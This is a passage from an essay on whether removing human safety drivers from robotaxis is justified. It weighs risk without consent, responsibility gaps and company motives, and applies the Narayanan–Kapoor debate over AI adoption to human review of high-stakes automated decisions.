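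Both researchers had reservations. Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between launching cars that are slightly better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. Groves told Said that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". The Cruise crash later ended Cruise's driverless service but did not halt the industry, as Waymo kept its permits and expanded. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that he had no influence on the report.

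### Risk without consent

Robotaxis, like ordinary drivers, put pedestrians at risk without their consent, but with robotaxis a company keeps the saved wages. We accept the risk from ordinary drivers partly because most of us benefit from driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed, more precisely, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

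Waymo's cars seem to meet the second half of Hansson's condition. They have injured 7 pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to injure 93, so even people who never ride in one are better off when it replaces an ordinary car. Cruise's cars crashed about twice as often as human drivers, exposing pedestrians in San Francisco to extra danger without any benefit to them.

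It is harder to judge whether removing the safety driver is fair. A person who runs a red light may die in the crash, which gives most drivers a strong reason to be careful. An empty robotaxi has nobody aboard who could be hurt, and its owner risks only money and permits. That doesn't make the car more dangerous, but the law has to provide some of the incentive to be careful that human drivers get from fear.

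The objection about consent is strongest when a company doesn't yet know how safe its cars are, because everyone on the street is then part of an experiment. RAND raised the possibility of allowing cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers, because early use might improve them quickly enough to save more lives overall. In that case, some people who had not volunteered would die so that others could be safer later. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists "risk subsidy" among the problems that a simple comparison with human drivers leaves out.

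Nobody can get consent from every pedestrian, so governments have to consent for them. In 2023, San Francisco officials objected to more driverless service, and a state commission approved it anyway. The state had the authority to do this, but the people most exposed to the cars had little say.

### New victims behind a lower total

A fall in deaths can also hide a change in who dies. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that every car in America becomes automated overnight and road deaths drop from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children hit in school-zone crosswalks by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He uses this scenario, which he doesn't expect to happen, to show that most people would reject a system that saved 30,000 lives in this way.

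The example is persuasive partly because the cars break the law. A company that knowingly let its cars run red lights in school zones would be negligent, however many lives it saved elsewhere, because it could fix the fault and save the children too. If nobody could fix it, the choice would be much harder. Keeping the cars off the road would save nearly all of the 10,000 children, but almost 40,000 other people would die each year instead.

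Koopman also describes a less extreme case, in which wealthy passengers become perfectly safe while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. He concludes that no single number is enough to judge whether a car is safe enough, because gains for one group can cancel out losses for another. Instead, he wants a car to pass several separate tests. It should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver, obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to, and add no substantial risk for any identifiable group.

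These tests seem right for finding problems. They are less convincing as absolute vetoes, because a tiny increase in risk for one group could then block a large reduction for everyone else. Koopman partly avoids this by counting only substantial increases, though someone still has to decide what is substantial.

Waymo does well at not transferring risk to pedestrians, whose injuries have fallen by even more than injuries overall. Its record on traffic law is worse, because its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The lower injury rate doesn't excuse this, since Waymo could correct the software without giving up any of that benefit.

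### Who answers for a death?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. Their makers can't fully predict what they will do, and he argued that people can't fairly be blamed for behavior they could neither foresee nor control. Three years later, Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmer nor the commanding officer nor the machine could properly be held responsible. He thought this made it wrong to use such weapons.

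The Cruise crash doesn't fit the theory well. Nobody foresaw the exact sequence of events, but people at Cruise had decided that a car should pull over after a side collision without waiting for a human. A builder who puts up weak scaffolding is responsible when it collapses, even if he couldn't have predicted the day or the victim. Similarly, a company can be responsible for taking an unreasonable risk even if it didn't foresee the accident.

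Responsibility is hard to assign in practice because it is spread across many people. One team writes the collision software, another labels the map, and executives decide when to remove the safety driver. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew. Koopman asks whether the remote assistant who mistook a red light for green would have been sued if someone had been badly hurt, and notes that assistants may live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happens.

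Making the company liable, as German law does with a car's owner, compensates the victim but doesn't give a bereaved family a person who has to explain the decision to remove the driver. A law could add that by requiring a named executive to sign the decision. Keeping a safety driver would also provide someone to hold responsible, but after Tempe that looks like a bad reason to employ one, because the driver could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

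### Does the motive matter?

If a car is safer without a safety driver, the company's wish to save on wages doesn't make pedestrians any worse off. Many useful safety improvements have also been profitable. We might think less of a company that cared only about the money, but its motive gives us no reason to put the driver back.

Motive matters much more while safety is uncertain, because an outsider has to rely on the company's judgment. Suppose half of all software releases are ready to drive alone. A cautious company removes the driver for 90% of the releases that are ready and 10% of those that aren't. A company desperate to cut costs removes the driver for all the ready releases and 60% of the others. Someone who sees a driverless car can be 90% confident that its software is ready if it belongs to the cautious company, but only 63% confident if it belongs to the desperate one.

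Although the percentages are invented, companies do face this pressure. By the earlier break-even calculation, removing the driver can be profitable even when it makes a car several times as dangerous, so a company that follows its profits will sometimes do it too soon. Koopman describes the industry's real race as getting human attention low enough to make money "without having a catastrophic mishap", which a company can manage for a while by luck.

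*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) identifies the underlying problem as deciding, before deployment, whether a car will be safer than a human driver. Crash data from tens of millions of miles largely resolve that question, so suspicion about a company's motives matters less once the data exist. Until then, a regulator has good reason to demand more evidence from a company that badly needs the savings.

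### Did cost or safety set the pace?

Robotaxis are one of the first cases in which companies stopped having humans constantly supervise a machine that can kill. One reading is that companies will remove human review to save money even where errors are lethal. Uber dropped its second operator so it could run more cars. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla removed people from the car before anyone could measure how often the software would cause deaths.

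The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much a company could expand at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in other high-stakes work for the same reason.

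Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the market rewarded safety. Waymo was careful and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes, and that the threat of losing a license kept companies in check.

The history supports part of this. Waymo started with a few cars in an easy suburb and took years to expand. But although safety concerns kept the early fleets small, companies did not have to demonstrate safety first, and Cruise lost its permits only after one of its cars had dragged someone. Four companies are also a small sample, and Waymo had Alphabet's money as well as a better safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much Tesla's attitude would hurt it. Since then, Tesla has removed its monitors on much weaker evidence than Waymo had, and has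 kept expanding.

Their essay even contains an argument for the cost reading. If a human has to approve every decision a machine makes, they write, the human usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic safe stops and systems that refer hard cases to a person. Robotaxi companies now do roughly this, so the two readings partly describe the same change but differ over whether the remaining checks are good enough.

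The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the explanation for the delay. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because their software needed far more data than a person does. If so, software that learns more efficiently could remove the delay. The essay also argues that the most aggressive users of a technology determine how fast it spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making.

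In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this reply mostly "talks past us". They think the number of users is weak evidence of risk, since much of doctors' AI use is mundane, such as transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing over their decisions.

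On robotaxis, each side is right about a different state. California stopped Cruise, so the most aggressive company there didn't set the pace. Texas required no driverless permit at the time, so Tesla could remove its monitors when it chose. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology itself. The robotaxi record is consistent with that too, since the delay lasted longer where an institution could impose one.

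### What driving has that other decisions lack

Driving has several features that helped people discover whether removing the driver was a mistake:

| Feature | In driving | Where it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent events | Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week | A decision that comes up once a year |
| Limited harm per event | Most crashes hurt a few people at most | A response to a missile warning |
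| Visible failures | Crashes leave damage, witnesses and video | A missed diagnosis that looks like the disease taking its course |
| A human benchmark | Police and insurers record human drivers' crashes | Decisions whose human error rate nobody has measured |
| A regulator that can stop operations | California suspended Cruise's permits | A secret military system, or an order already carried out |

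Frequent decisions are faster to test. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than 1% of decisions requires observing about 300 decisions without a fatal mistake. A robotaxi makes that many decisions in a short trip, whereas testing a decision that comes up once a year would take 300 years. Simulated decisions can help, but nobody can check the simulation's accuracy without real ones.

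People can learn from mistakes when the harm is limited. A Waymo executive quoted in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) said that AI in the physical world has no "reboot or reload or refresh". That is true for the person a car hits, but the company can still ground its fleet before the same fault kills a second person, whereas a mistaken missile launch could kill thousands before anyone corrected it. Robotaxis still carry some of this danger because they share software. Groves told Said that RAND's modeling left out the possibility of hackers turning the cars into weapons.

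Cost is a weaker reason to remove human review from rare decisions than to remove safety drivers. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and catches half of all errors, and an error would do $1 billion of harm. The review is worth paying for if the chance of an error is more than one in 500,000. A safety driver is expensive because someone has to watch hundreds of thousands of uneventful miles for each crash prevented. Someone who reviews one large decision a year costs almost nothing, and may have hours to think instead of two seconds. If an organization removes that person, the reason is more likely to be speed or competition than wages. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument because it involves secrecy and has its own dynamics.

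The pressure to save money is more worrying when decisions are frequent and failures are hard to see. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor had often found the problem first. In real hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Researchers found the fault by comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes. Without that comparison, any deaths among the missed patients would have looked like ordinary deaths from sepsis.

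The removal of human review can also be hard to notice. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is easy to spot, and California requires a permit before that happens. But a doctor who has stopped checking a tool's advice still signs the same forms. A hospital could bring this about by giving each doctor twice as many alerts to review, without ever formally deciding to remove human review.

A regulator would have to look for these problems before anyone complained. According to Stephen Downes's summary, Kapoor later argued against extraordinary government interventions, partly because they tend to restrict activity over anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones. Downes disagrees with that argument. Waiting for demonstrated harm is defensible with a small robotaxi fleet, because the first harm is likely to be a single crash and the state can then suspend the cars, but it is a bad rule for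 a decision that could kill thousands of people the first time it goes wrong.
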